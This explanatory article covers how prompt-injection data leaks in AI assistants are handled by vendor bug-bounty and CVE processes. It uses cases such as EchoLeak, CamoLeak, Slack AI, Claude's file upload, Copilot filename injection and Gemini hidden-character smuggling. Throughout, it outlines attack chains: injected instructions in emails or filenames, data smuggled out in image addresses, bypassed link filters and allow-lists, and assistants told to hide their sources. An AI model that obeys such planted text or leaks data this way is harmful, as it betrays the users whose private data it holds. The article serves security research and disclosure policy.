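# How prompt-injection data leaks are classified, scored and rewarded in vulnerability programs

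## What is a prompt-injection data leak, and what happens when one is reported?

A prompt-injection data leak is a security failure in an AI assistant. While working for a user, the assistant reads text written by an outsider, and the text causes it to send the user's private data to that outsider. Email assistants, document search tools, coding assistants and AI browsers can all leak data this way. Software companies mostly handle reports of these leaks through their existing system for ordinary software flaws, which includes identifiers, severity scores and cash rewards.

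Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. It is "indirect" when the text arrives in content the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Data leaks start with indirect injection because the attacker normally cannot log in to the victim's assistant and can reach it only through what it reads.

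### How an assistant assembles its input

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The model does not contain the user's files, so for an assistant to answer questions about them, another program has to find the relevant passages and add them to the model's input. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The input then contains the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved passages.

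Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and the other Office applications. It searches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Most of that material comes from inside the organisation, but anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in the mailbox.

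The model has only weak clues about who supplied each piece of its input. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) reprints the programmer Simon Willison's explanation that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave much the same account in December 2025, saying that the model has no separate categories for data and instructions. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* gives the wording as "there is only ever 'next token'". A vendor can label the pasted email as untrusted, but the label is more text, and the model may not give it the weight the vendor hoped for.

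Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compared this problem to one in the old American telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard fixed this by moving the control signals onto a separate channel. Programmers can similarly prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field, by passing the command and the data to the database separately.

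Nobody has an equivalent for language models. The usual countermeasures are to detect suspicious text, to train the model to prioritise real instructions over text that only looks like instructions, and to mark which parts of the input are data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* objects that all of them try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully mitigate the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* went further and reported the countermeasures as "doomed to failure". The safer reading is that they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that it fails.

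### The three conditions of a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that must all be present for a confused model to leak data. The assistant must have access to private data. It must be exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have created. It must also be able to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to extract the data.

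That last item is the exfiltration channel, which often looks harmless. Many assistants can show pictures in their answers. To show one, the user's browser has to request it from a web address, and that address can contain other text, including a line from a confidential document. Whoever runs the server at that address can then read the line in the server's log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

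A leak requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an exfiltration channel, so removing any one of them prevents it. But customers want at least the first two, since an email assistant is of little use if it can't read private mail or mail from strangers. The exfiltration channel is usually the easiest to remove, though finding every channel in a large product is hard.

### EchoLeak

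The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the Israeli-founded startup Aim Security made public on June 11, 2025. (Aim's research group, Aim Labs, has since become part of the network security company Cato Networks.)

The attack began with an email to an employee of the target organisation. Anyone could send it, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search retrieved the email as relevant and added it to the model's input along with internal material. The model followed the instructions in the email, picking out sensitive information from that input and writing it into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker.

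Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, nothing happens until the user asks Copilot something. The attack still counts as zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant normally. Aim had earlier built weaker versions. A one-click version required the victim to follow a link in Copilot's answer, and another required accepting an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site.

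Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this general type, and four separate safeguards stood in the way. All four failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. Aim worded the email as if it were addressed to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise every notation in which a link can be written.
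- A content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a web page may load things, stopped the browser from contacting unknown servers. One Microsoft service on the approved list would itself fetch outside addresses on request.
- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the user. The email told it not to.

Only the first of these has much to do with AI. The second and third are filtering gaps of a kind that web security researchers have been finding for decades, and Ravia describes the chain as a mix of traditional vulnerabilities with an AI vulnerability at its core. This complicates classification, because somebody has to decide whether the flaw is the model following injected instructions, the gap in the filter or the overly permissive list.

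Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the core of the attack, where untrusted content causes an assistant to use data that the content's author could not reach. Ravia compares this to a low-privilege program getting a high-privilege one to open files on its behalf. The NCSC describes nearly the same problem with the phrase "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program that has more authority than the party steering it.

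Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, call the attack the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The product was real, but the attack was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short post that borrows Aim's title, saw less novelty in it and called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are accurate, because the mechanism was familiar but Aim made it work without a click, in one of the most widely used office products.

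### Point fixes and structural fixes

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, then found related problems in May. It finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its research until the repair was finished. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the five months from report to resolution were on the "(very) high side", partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

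Gruss also distinguished ad hoc controls from a new design that separates trusted instructions more clearly from untrusted data. An ad hoc control is a point fix, which closes one reported path. A new design of this kind is a structural fix, which prevents untrusted text from directing the use of private data. The telephone companies' separate signalling channel was a structural fix, whereas a rule against whistling that particular note would have been a point fix.

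Reddy and Gujral mention that after EchoLeak, Microsoft made changes that strip certain links and embedded images out of incoming external content, which closes particular paths for a leak. They also relay reports of options that keep Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in certain contexts. Copilot may then miss something relevant, but this comes nearer to removing one of the three conditions, the exposure to untrusted content. Their own first recommendation is to partition the prompt by putting tags around external text and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. This relies on the model respecting the tags, so the NCSC's objection applies to it. Their proposal for access control based on provenance has a better claim to being a structural fix, provided that ordinary software enforces it outside the model. Once an outsider's email was in the input,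 the software would block the release of certain data or contact with certain addresses, whatever the model wrote.

On December 3, 2026, eighteen months after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click chains in the same product. Microsoft has patched all three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). New chains are roughly what one would expect if the 2025 repairs had closed particular paths but left trusted and untrusted text mixed together.

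### The path of a report

The EchoLeak report went to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives vulnerability reports for all the company's products. Other large vendors have similar offices, and they all use several of the same terms.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer, under published rules, to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products. Microsoft's program paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026).

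A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability, so everyone discussing the flaw knows they mean the same one. EchoLeak's identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these identifiers, often a vendor for its own products. Microsoft is a CNA and assigned EchoLeak's identifier, according to Lutra Security's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

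The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw rather than individual flaws. CVE records use its categories to label flaws, and EchoLeak's record is labelled CWE-74, a broad category for injection.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that turns a flaw's properties, such as whether the victim has to click anything, into a severity score from 0 to 10. Two organisations can score the same flaw differently. For example, Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both a 9.3 and a 7.5 for EchoLeak.

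Microsoft publishes an account of what happens to a report after submission. Set out by who makes each decision, it looks like this:

| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The researcher | Whether to report privately, and with what evidence |
| Triage | The response center | Whether the report describes a security vulnerability at all, typically within two US business days |
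| Severity | The response center, with product engineers | Whether they can reproduce the problem and how serious it is, in up to two weeks |
| Fix | The product's engineering team | What to change and when to release it |
| Payment | A separate bounty team | Whether the report is eligible (accepted for payment under the program's rules) |
| CVE | Microsoft, as CNA for its own products | Whether the flaw gets a public number |
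| Publication | Microsoft for its advisory, the researcher for the research | When to speak, and in how much detail |

Severity has the most influence on what happens to a report. If the assessors rate a case Important or Critical, it goes to the engineers. If they rate it Low or Moderate, or conclude that the product is behaving as designed, the response center closes the case without a fix, though it may consider the report when developing later versions. The researcher's portal then displays the status "Complete", and Microsoft warns that in this situation the status does not mean the problem has been fixed.

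Since October 20, 2026, Microsoft has also used "Complete" to grade submissions (Microsoft, 2026). Each report is graded Complete or Not Complete, and an eligible Complete report may earn more. A Complete report needs clear steps to reproduce the issue, a reliable and minimal demonstration, the attack conditions, the impact and, as far as possible, the root cause. The grade does not measure severity or guarantee payment. Even if a report is graded Complete and its case is also marked Complete, the issue may not be fixed and the researcher may not be paid.

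The root-cause requirement fits prompt injection a little awkwardly. At one level, every such leak has the same root cause, which is that the model reads trusted and untrusted text together. Microsoft already knows this, so the new information in a report is the path the leak takes. Microsoft asks for a separate submission for each issue and marks a case as a duplicate when it requires the same fix as another. Two leaks with the same root cause can therefore be separate cases if the engineers plan to fix them separately.

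Microsoft handles payment separately from the fix. Its bounty team reviews a report after the severity assessment is finished, and Microsoft has sole discretion over what qualifies. Researchers may receive an award before the flaw is fixed, and the company tells them not to take payment as a sign that the fix is done. They must also keep the details confidential until the flaw is fixed. A leak can therefore earn its finder money while the public knows nothing about it, and the payment does not oblige anyone to write it up afterwards. A second researcher who reports the same flaw usually gets no money, even though the flaw is real and Microsoft fixes it.

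A vulnerability can be fixed without receiving a CVE. As a release approaches, researchers can use the portal to check how their name will appear in the "upcoming CVE or Online Services Acknowledgment". An Online Services Acknowledgment is a public thank-you that need not come with a CVE number. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no update to install, and without a CVE or a researcher's article they may never learn that a vulnerability existed. EchoLeak had both a CVE and an article. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on April 9, 2025, two months before it became public.

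Publication is the one step the vendor does not fully control. Microsoft asks researchers to wait for the fix, and generally recommends waiting another 30 days so customers can update. It can make bounty payments depend on good behaviour, but researchers who do not want the money can publish at any time, and some do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* (2026) reported that on May 27, 2026 Microsoft criticised the release of details about six vulnerabilities in its products before patches were available.

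## Is such a leak a vulnerability, or the product working as intended?

Before scoring a report or paying for it, a vendor has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability. This is easy for most flaws. If a stranger can open a customer's files by changing a number in a web address, the vendor did not intend that, and an engineer can point to the missing check. After a prompt-injection data leak, the engineer may find that every access check worked and that the assistant did what the vendor built it to do, which was to read the user's email and files and write answers from them.

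People disagree about such cases partly because they use "prompt injection" to mean different things. Some use it for the model's tendency to follow text from outsiders, others for the whole chain of events that ends with a customer's data on an attacker's server. Once these meanings are separated, three positions remain, which can be called the disclosure view, the limitation view and the technique view.

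### Three positions

On the disclosure view, a leak is a vulnerability because private data reached someone who wasn't authorised to have it. How the data got there affects how to fix the leak, but not whether it counts as a vulnerability. Aim's term for EchoLeak, "LLM scope violation", reflects this view, since Reddy and Gujral explain the term as a violation of the AI's trust boundary.

The security writer Daniel Miessler goes further and counts the injection itself as a vulnerability, whatever its consequences. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) responds to the common argument that a problem nobody can fix must be a limitation rather than a flaw. He replies that not all vulnerabilities have patches, and he seems right on that point. People could manipulate the telephone network by whistling its control tones for years before the companies had a separate signalling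 channel to move to, and it would be odd to say the network wasn't vulnerable during that time.

On the limitation view, language models follow text, vendors already know this, and another demonstration adds nothing. Willison told an interviewer that he sees prompt injection as "an inherent property" of language models and not as a bug, according to the online publication Assured (2026). Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote, "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries," in a passage that Willison posted in October 2025 (Willison, 2025). If a vulnerability is a way across a boundary, and a model has no internal boundaries, then nothing that happens inside the model can be a vulnerability.

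Vendors who call such a leak a limitation rather than a vulnerability usually argue that the assistant works with the user's own access rights, so the user could have read anything it reads. GitHub says of its MCP server, which connects AI programs to GitHub, that "it can reach whatever you can reach".

There is also a practical case for the limitation view, because an attacker can reword a blocked instruction in endless ways and a vendor that opened a case for every wording would never finish. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (mbgsec, 2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury calls successful injections demonstrations rather than "vulnerabilities to be patched". He would treat them like malware, which is an inherent risk of any general-purpose operating system. He still supports disclosure, since vendors can make risky choices without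 realising it, but he thinks it should concern the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

That is close to the technique view, which the bug hunter Thacker (2025) argues for in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, though he once thought otherwise. He now considers prompt injection "very often a delivery mechanism", sometimes a vulnerability but almost never the root cause. In his view, the real bug is whatever the injection was able to do. In EchoLeak, that would be the gap in the link filter or the overly permissive list of approved sites. He thinks the confusion leads developers to fix the wrong things first and costs bounty hunters money, and he admits that he has a stake as one of them.

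Vendors' responses give the technique view a good deal of support. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, and fixes followed for Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and many others. The vendors fixed the leaks by changing a component they could change, although none had found a way to stop models from following instructions from untrusted sources.

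Willison says that prompt injection isn't a bug, but he wrote in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that a chat interface has a "data exfiltration prompt injection vulnerability" if it sees both private and untrusted data and displays images. These statements are consistent if the injection is a property of the model and the leak is a flaw in the product around it. GitHub fixed the Copilot Chat leak in 2024 by blocking images from untrusted domains.

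The technique view is harder to defend when no component is obviously at fault. Suppose a vendor promotes an assistant for its ability to email anyone without asking each time, and an injected instruction makes it send a customer's contract to a stranger. No filter has failed, and no list of approved sites was too long. One could call the missing confirmation step the vulnerability, but the vendor left it out on purpose. The contract has still leaked, which makes Miessler's point about patches persuasive here.

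### How far the user's permissions go

EchoLeak is a useful test of the permissions argument because the data moved twice. Copilot first gathered material that the employee was entitled to read, and the argument fully covers this step. Some of that material then went to an attacker who was not entitled to read it, and the employee had not decided to share it. An accountant may be allowed to read the payroll but not to send it to a competitor, and most rules about confidential information depend on that difference. The employee's permissions explain how Copilot got the data, but they don't justify its disclosure to the attacker.

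Microsoft had put a link filter and a content security policy in place to keep data from leaving, so it can hardly maintain that the leak was part of the design. That holds even if, as a defender of the limitation view could reply, no access rule prevented Copilot from sending the data, just as none would have prevented the employee from pasting it into an email.

Microsoft did not hold to that in practice. It fixed EchoLeak and assigned it a CVE, although its later account is a little grudging. Microsoft describes EchoLeak and similar incidents as valuable "not because the tools 'failed' in a conventional sense" but because they reveal unexpected ways to misuse AI.

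In 2026, the data security company Varonis found SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. One click on a link could expose emails, security codes and other content from the victim's mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Although Copilot could search all of these places on the victim's behalf, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, which suggests that acting within the user's permissions is not a full defence.

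Even among vendors, then, few accept the strict limitation view once a leak has been completed. The view has more support when nobody has lost any data, or when the user agreed to the step that caused the loss. Most of the disputes below are about whether a report fits one of those two cases.

### Slack and Anthropic change their answers

An early dispute concerned Slack AI, the assistant in Salesforce's workplace chat service. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that one member of a Slack workspace could steer another member's assistant by posting instructions in a public channel. When the second member asked about something in a private channel, the answer could include a link with the private text in its address. Clicking the link sent the text to the attacker.

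Slack at first replied that members can search public channels whether or not they have joined them, and that this was intended behaviour. This was true but did not address PromptArmor's objection, which was about where the private messages went. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack deployed a patch and described the problem as phishing that required an account in the same workspace and very specific circumstances.

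Slack could cite the need for a click in its defense, but that is a fragile safeguard in a chat program. Willison has pointed out that services such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch links to show a preview, which is known as "unfurling". If an assistant posts a link containing private text where that happens, fetching the preview can leak the text without a click.

Anthropic's reversal was faster and more explicit. It had recently let Claude's code-running tool make network requests, by default only to a short list of approved domains. This setting was called "Package managers only", after the services programmers use to download software. Rehberger noticed that the list also included Anthropic's own API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how he planted instructions in a document. When a user had Claude analyse it, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation and uploaded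 it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

Rehberger reported this on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as ineligible, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the flaw was in the default network settings. He distinguished safety from security in general terms: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that leaks of this kind are eligible for reporting and that closing the case had been a process mistake.

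Anthropic could have reasonably defended its first answer. Claude had used only the user's access and contacted only an approved domain. Anthropic's documentation also warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. But Rehberger could suggest an ordinary fix. The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the code runs, could ensure that Claude communicates only with the logged-in user's account. That check would not depend on the model recognising an attack, so its absence is hard to describe as a limitation of language models.

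People can agree that something is a vulnerability without agreeing on who has to deal with it. A few months later, PromptArmor used the same approved domain to take files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works in folders on the user's computer. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* connects the method to Rehberger's October report. PromptArmor said it published because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk but left users to manage it, telling them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops.

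### A filename in GitHub Copilot Chat

The security company Tenable had less success with Microsoft, and its case is the hardest of the disputes to judge. It concerns GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that runs inside Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code. The assistant's input includes a list of the files in the project folder, so a file whose name reads like an instruction can influence the model's output. An attacker could put such a file in a shared project that someone else then downloads.

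Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* demonstrates an attack in which the assistant ran a script from the folder, and the script sent a file's contents to an outside server. Tenable acknowledged that the attack did not work every time and that some of the actions needed the user's approval. But it argued that users in agent mode, where the assistant carries out a series of steps, may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them.

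Tenable first contacted GitHub on July 9, 2025. GitHub accepted reports only through the bounty platform HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On August 6 Tenable contacted Microsoft, which owns GitHub and maintains this extension. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video through its portal, but Tenable did not see the requests until September. On October 3 Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability because it was consistent with the intended design of Workspace Trust. Tenable repeated the attack on October 20 and sent Microsoft a draft of its advisory. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers, but Tenable tells readers in the advisory not to expect a fix.

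When someone opens a folder, the editor's Workspace Trust feature prompts them to say whether they trust whoever wrote the files in it. If they decline, Copilot Chat is unavailable, as the technology news site The Stack explains. Microsoft therefore holds that the user had already chosen to trust the folder.

This argument has some merit, because programmers routinely run setup scripts from projects they trust, and a malicious one can steal files even when no AI is involved. Tenable itself calls running such a script a plausible action in many projects. The filename made the script more likely to run, but the user had agreed to open a folder of code from that author.

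The user's agreement is weak support for this answer. People have to decide whether to trust the folder before they have had much chance to inspect it, and refusing means giving up the assistant. Tenable had found the same problem in Windsurf, a rival coding tool whose maker said that Workspace Trust "somewhat" mitigated it. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* points out that users who decline lose the AI chat features there too. Anyone who installed the product for its AI will click yes, so the click is little evidence of how carefully they judged whoever wrote the files.

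The chat agent in Eclipse Theia, an open-source base for building code editors, had the same weakness to file and folder names. Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names* treats it as a vulnerability and requests a CVE. In Theia, however, the attack could use AI chat features that remained available in untrusted workspaces, so declining to trust the folder did not protect the user. If the trust question is the security boundary, the attack bypassed it in Theia, whereas in Copilot it took place after the user had trusted the folder. The two decisions would then be compatible.

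Microsoft and GitHub did not dismiss every leak from their coding assistant. That same summer, GitHub accepted a report about a flaw later named CamoLeak. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) describes how injected text could make Copilot Chat reveal secrets and source code from private repositories. The data left through an image service that GitHub ran. According to the software company MintMCP, GitHub received the report in June 2025 and turned off images in Copilot Chat on August 14. The victim of CamoLeak had no comparable warning about trust that GitHub could cite afterwards.

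### Hidden characters in Gemini

The Gemini dispute was over what the researcher had demonstrated. "ASCII smuggling" hides text in special characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model still reads. Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail found that Google's assistant Gemini would follow text hidden this way in calendar invitations. He reported it on September 18, 2025, and Google declined to act, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's stated reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means deceiving a person into doing something harmful.

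Markopoulos's two demonstrations against Gemini could do harm, but neither sent the victim's private data anywhere. His own account, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* (vict0ni), describes an invitation that made Gemini report a false organiser, description and meeting link, even if the victim had never accepted it. In the other test, Gemini recommended a malicious website as a place to buy a phone. Press coverage made the flaw sound like a data leak. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) had a headline about sensitive information going to a stranger, and explained that hidden text could instruct the assistant to search an inbox.

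Google's answer therefore fits the evidence it received better than the headlines do. The word "only" is harder to defend. Hidden text lets an attacker give Gemini instructions, and the damage depends on what Gemini can access and which exfiltration channels are open. Tenable described one such channel in its Gemini research, after finding a way past Google's earlier defences. "Social engineering" is also a strange label for a message the target cannot see. People who receive a suspicious email can at least read it and question it, but here the calendar showed an ordinary meeting while the assistant, which the user had reason to trust, described a different one.

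Google declined the report even though software can remove such characters before the model receives them. That fix also makes it hard for Google to blame the nature of language models. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack in Markopoulos's tests, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

### John Russell's Copilot reports

The same comparison between products came up in early 2026, when the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four issues in Microsoft Copilot that the company had rejected. According to a summary by the IT company TecnetOne, he used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, which is the vendor's standing instructions to the model. He also uploaded forbidden file types by encoding them as text, and ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

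The blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as telling him that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, its effects stayed within the user's own session, and no data was accessed without authorisation.

Some commentators sided with Microsoft, arguing that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs that Copilot accepted, so the fault had to lie in Microsoft's checks. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing can be done, although a model that refuses one wording may accept another. But Microsoft's reasons did not rest on that claim. Claude's refusals are evidence that Copilot could be stricter, but not that it let anyone obtain something belonging to someone else.

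The system prompt was the least promising of Russell's findings, since Microsoft states in its bug bar that extracting one is not a vulnerability. Whether bypassing the upload filter counts as a vulnerability depends on whom the filter is meant to protect. If it is meant to protect users from dangerous files, a user who disguises a file and uploads it is taking a risk with their own session. If it is meant to protect Microsoft's servers, the isolated environment provides a further barrier, and Russell's commands ran inside it.

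Microsoft has accepted a report about that environment from researchers who got further. In 2025 the security company Eye Security obtained root access (full administrator rights) in Copilot's sandbox. It reported that it gained nothing from this access, as it found no files of interest and could not break out of the sandbox. Microsoft still fixed the flaw as a vulnerability of moderate severity, although it normally closes such cases without a fix, and gave the researchers an acknowledgment but no money. It probably accepted the report because the sandbox is meant for running commands, but not for gaining administrator rights.

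### What separates accepted reports from rejected ones

Four features come up repeatedly in these decisions: whether another person was harmed, whether the attack bypassed a confirmation step, whether it crossed a documented boundary, and whether the vendor had a component it could fix. The table combines the second and third because a confirmation step is in effect a boundary.

| Report | Another person's data reached the attacker | Boundary or confirmation step bypassed | Component that could be fixed | Decision |
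|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Link filter and content security policy | Both of these | Accepted |
| CamoLeak | Yes | Content security policy | Image display | Accepted |
| Slack AI | Yes, after a click | Privacy of a channel | Links in answers | Rejected, then patched |
| Claude file upload | Yes | Network restriction, through an approved domain | Check on the receiving account | Closed, then reversed |
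| Copilot Chat filename | Yes, if the user approved the steps | None, according to Microsoft | Handling of filenames | Rejected |
| Gemini hidden characters | Not demonstrated | None | Filtering of characters | Rejected |
| Russell's Copilot reports | No | None, according to Microsoft | Upload filter | Rejected |
| Copilot sandbox root access | No | Limit on administrator rights | Sandbox configuration | Accepted as moderate |

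The best single guide to whether a leak counts as a vulnerability is whether it harms someone other than the attacker. When a demonstration sent a victim's data to an attacker without the victim's consent, the vendor accepted the report, sometimes after first rejecting it. In its Copilot bounty rules, Microsoft lists injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker among those that typically earn nothing. A transcript of the assistant misbehaving is therefore a weak report on its own, but it becomes much stronger if the researcher also shows a second test account losing a file.

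Confirmation steps explain the main exception, the Copilot filename case. A user who approves an action takes on some of the responsibility for it, and GitHub applies the same reasoning to suggested changes that a user accepts. A vendor can therefore turn a vulnerability into a user's decision by adding a dialog box, even if nobody reads it. This reasoning doesn't cover attacks that prevent the dialog from appearing, because the user never approves the action. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes attacks that rewrite an agent's configuration so that it will use dangerous tools without asking.

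One Copilot flaw allowed access to files outside the project folder without the user's approval, so injected text could have led to a leak, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the CVE system, assigned the flaw its CVE, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), so the CVE doesn't prove that Microsoft considered it a vulnerability. Microsoft does seem to recognise the project folder as a boundary, since Visual Studio Code users must now confirm before files outside the workspace are read or written, as The Stack reports.

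Documentation can support either the researcher or the vendor. Rehberger could argue that users would reasonably assume a setting called "Package managers only" was safe. Microsoft could cite Workspace Trust to argue that the product had behaved as described. Because vendors write the documentation, they have some control over which boundaries researchers can later accuse them of failing to enforce.

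Having a fixable component is the weakest of the four predictors of whether a vendor will accept a report, since every report in the table had one, including those that vendors rejected. It is more useful for answering the limitation view, because once a researcher can name a check that ordinary software could perform, the vendor has to give some other reason for refusing.

The table contains only published cases, and disputes make better articles than quiet agreement, so it cannot show how often vendors accept such reports. Some reports also get no clear answer. Willison found that in "an alarming number of cases" from Rehberger's 2025 research, the vendor had not fixed the problem within the 90 or 120 days allowed before publication. The outcome also depends on who reads the report. Rehberger's Claude submission involved another person's data, a network restriction that failed to contain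 it and an obvious fix, but Anthropic still closed the report within an hour.

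## When does a leak get a CVE number?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out when a CNA ought to give a flaw a CVE number. The current version took effect on August 25, 2026. The rules use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for choices left to the CNA. Most provisions that affect prompt injection use "should", so a vendor can depart from them without breaking a requirement.

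### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also describes a vulnerability as anything about the product that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

A completed prompt-injection data leak fits both descriptions. Private data has reached an outsider, and a company doesn't need a written policy for its internal email to be off limits to outsiders. The word "implicit" also weakens the argument that the assistant only used the employee's own permissions, because a policy about who may receive data can exist without an access rule to enforce it. The weakness doesn't need a known fix either, since CNAs should assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available", which is close to Miessler's position.

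The rules on default settings are less favourable to researchers. A CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. Rehberger could have cited this rule against Claude's "Package managers only" setting. But a CNA may decline if the default is well documented and widely known, and it should decline if the problem results from a well-documented change that an authorised user made. Microsoft's answer about Workspace Trust resembles the last case, since the user chose to trust the folder.

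In August 2026 the program also clarified that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability in itself, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. In EchoLeak, getting an email past the prompt-injection classifier would probably not qualify, but the link filter's failure to recognise one way of writing a link probably would, because a programmer can identify and correct the mistake. This is roughly the technique view. However, the whole chain also meets the general definition, so Microsoft could give EchoLeak a CVE number without deciding which part was flawed.

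Flaws that can be fixed separately should get separate CVE numbers, but a CNA that is unsure should assign only one. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) describes SearchLeak as a chain of three bugs, to which Microsoft assigned a single CVE. A single number makes the incident easy to refer to, but a CVE count will include only one flaw, though engineers may have had to repair three.

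Another rule covers products that inherit a flaw from a component. If there is a secure way to use the component, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, one number covers them all. Someone who sees prompt injection as a limitation of the language model might therefore want a single CVE for the model. Microsoft has instead given its Copilot leaks separate CVEs. Under this rule, that makes sense only if a vendor can build a secure product around a model that confuses instructions with data.

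### Who decides, and how to appeal

Under CVE's "right of first refusal", the CNA with the most appropriate responsibility for a product, usually its vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. Microsoft therefore decides first on flaws in Copilot, and it has wide discretion over questions such as how much evidence is enough and whether a flaw could cause significant harm.

A CNA's discretion has some limits. It must not refuse to assign a CVE number solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule covers a vendor's finding that none exists.

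A researcher who disagrees with the vendor has different options depending on the circumstances:

- **The flaw is not public, and the vendor says it is not a vulnerability.** The researcher has to use the program's dispute process, after first trying to settle the matter with the vendor. The current dispute policy dates from July 2, 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.
- **The flaw is not public, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but will not number it.** The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs do not. A researcher who is also a suitable CNA can assign the number directly.
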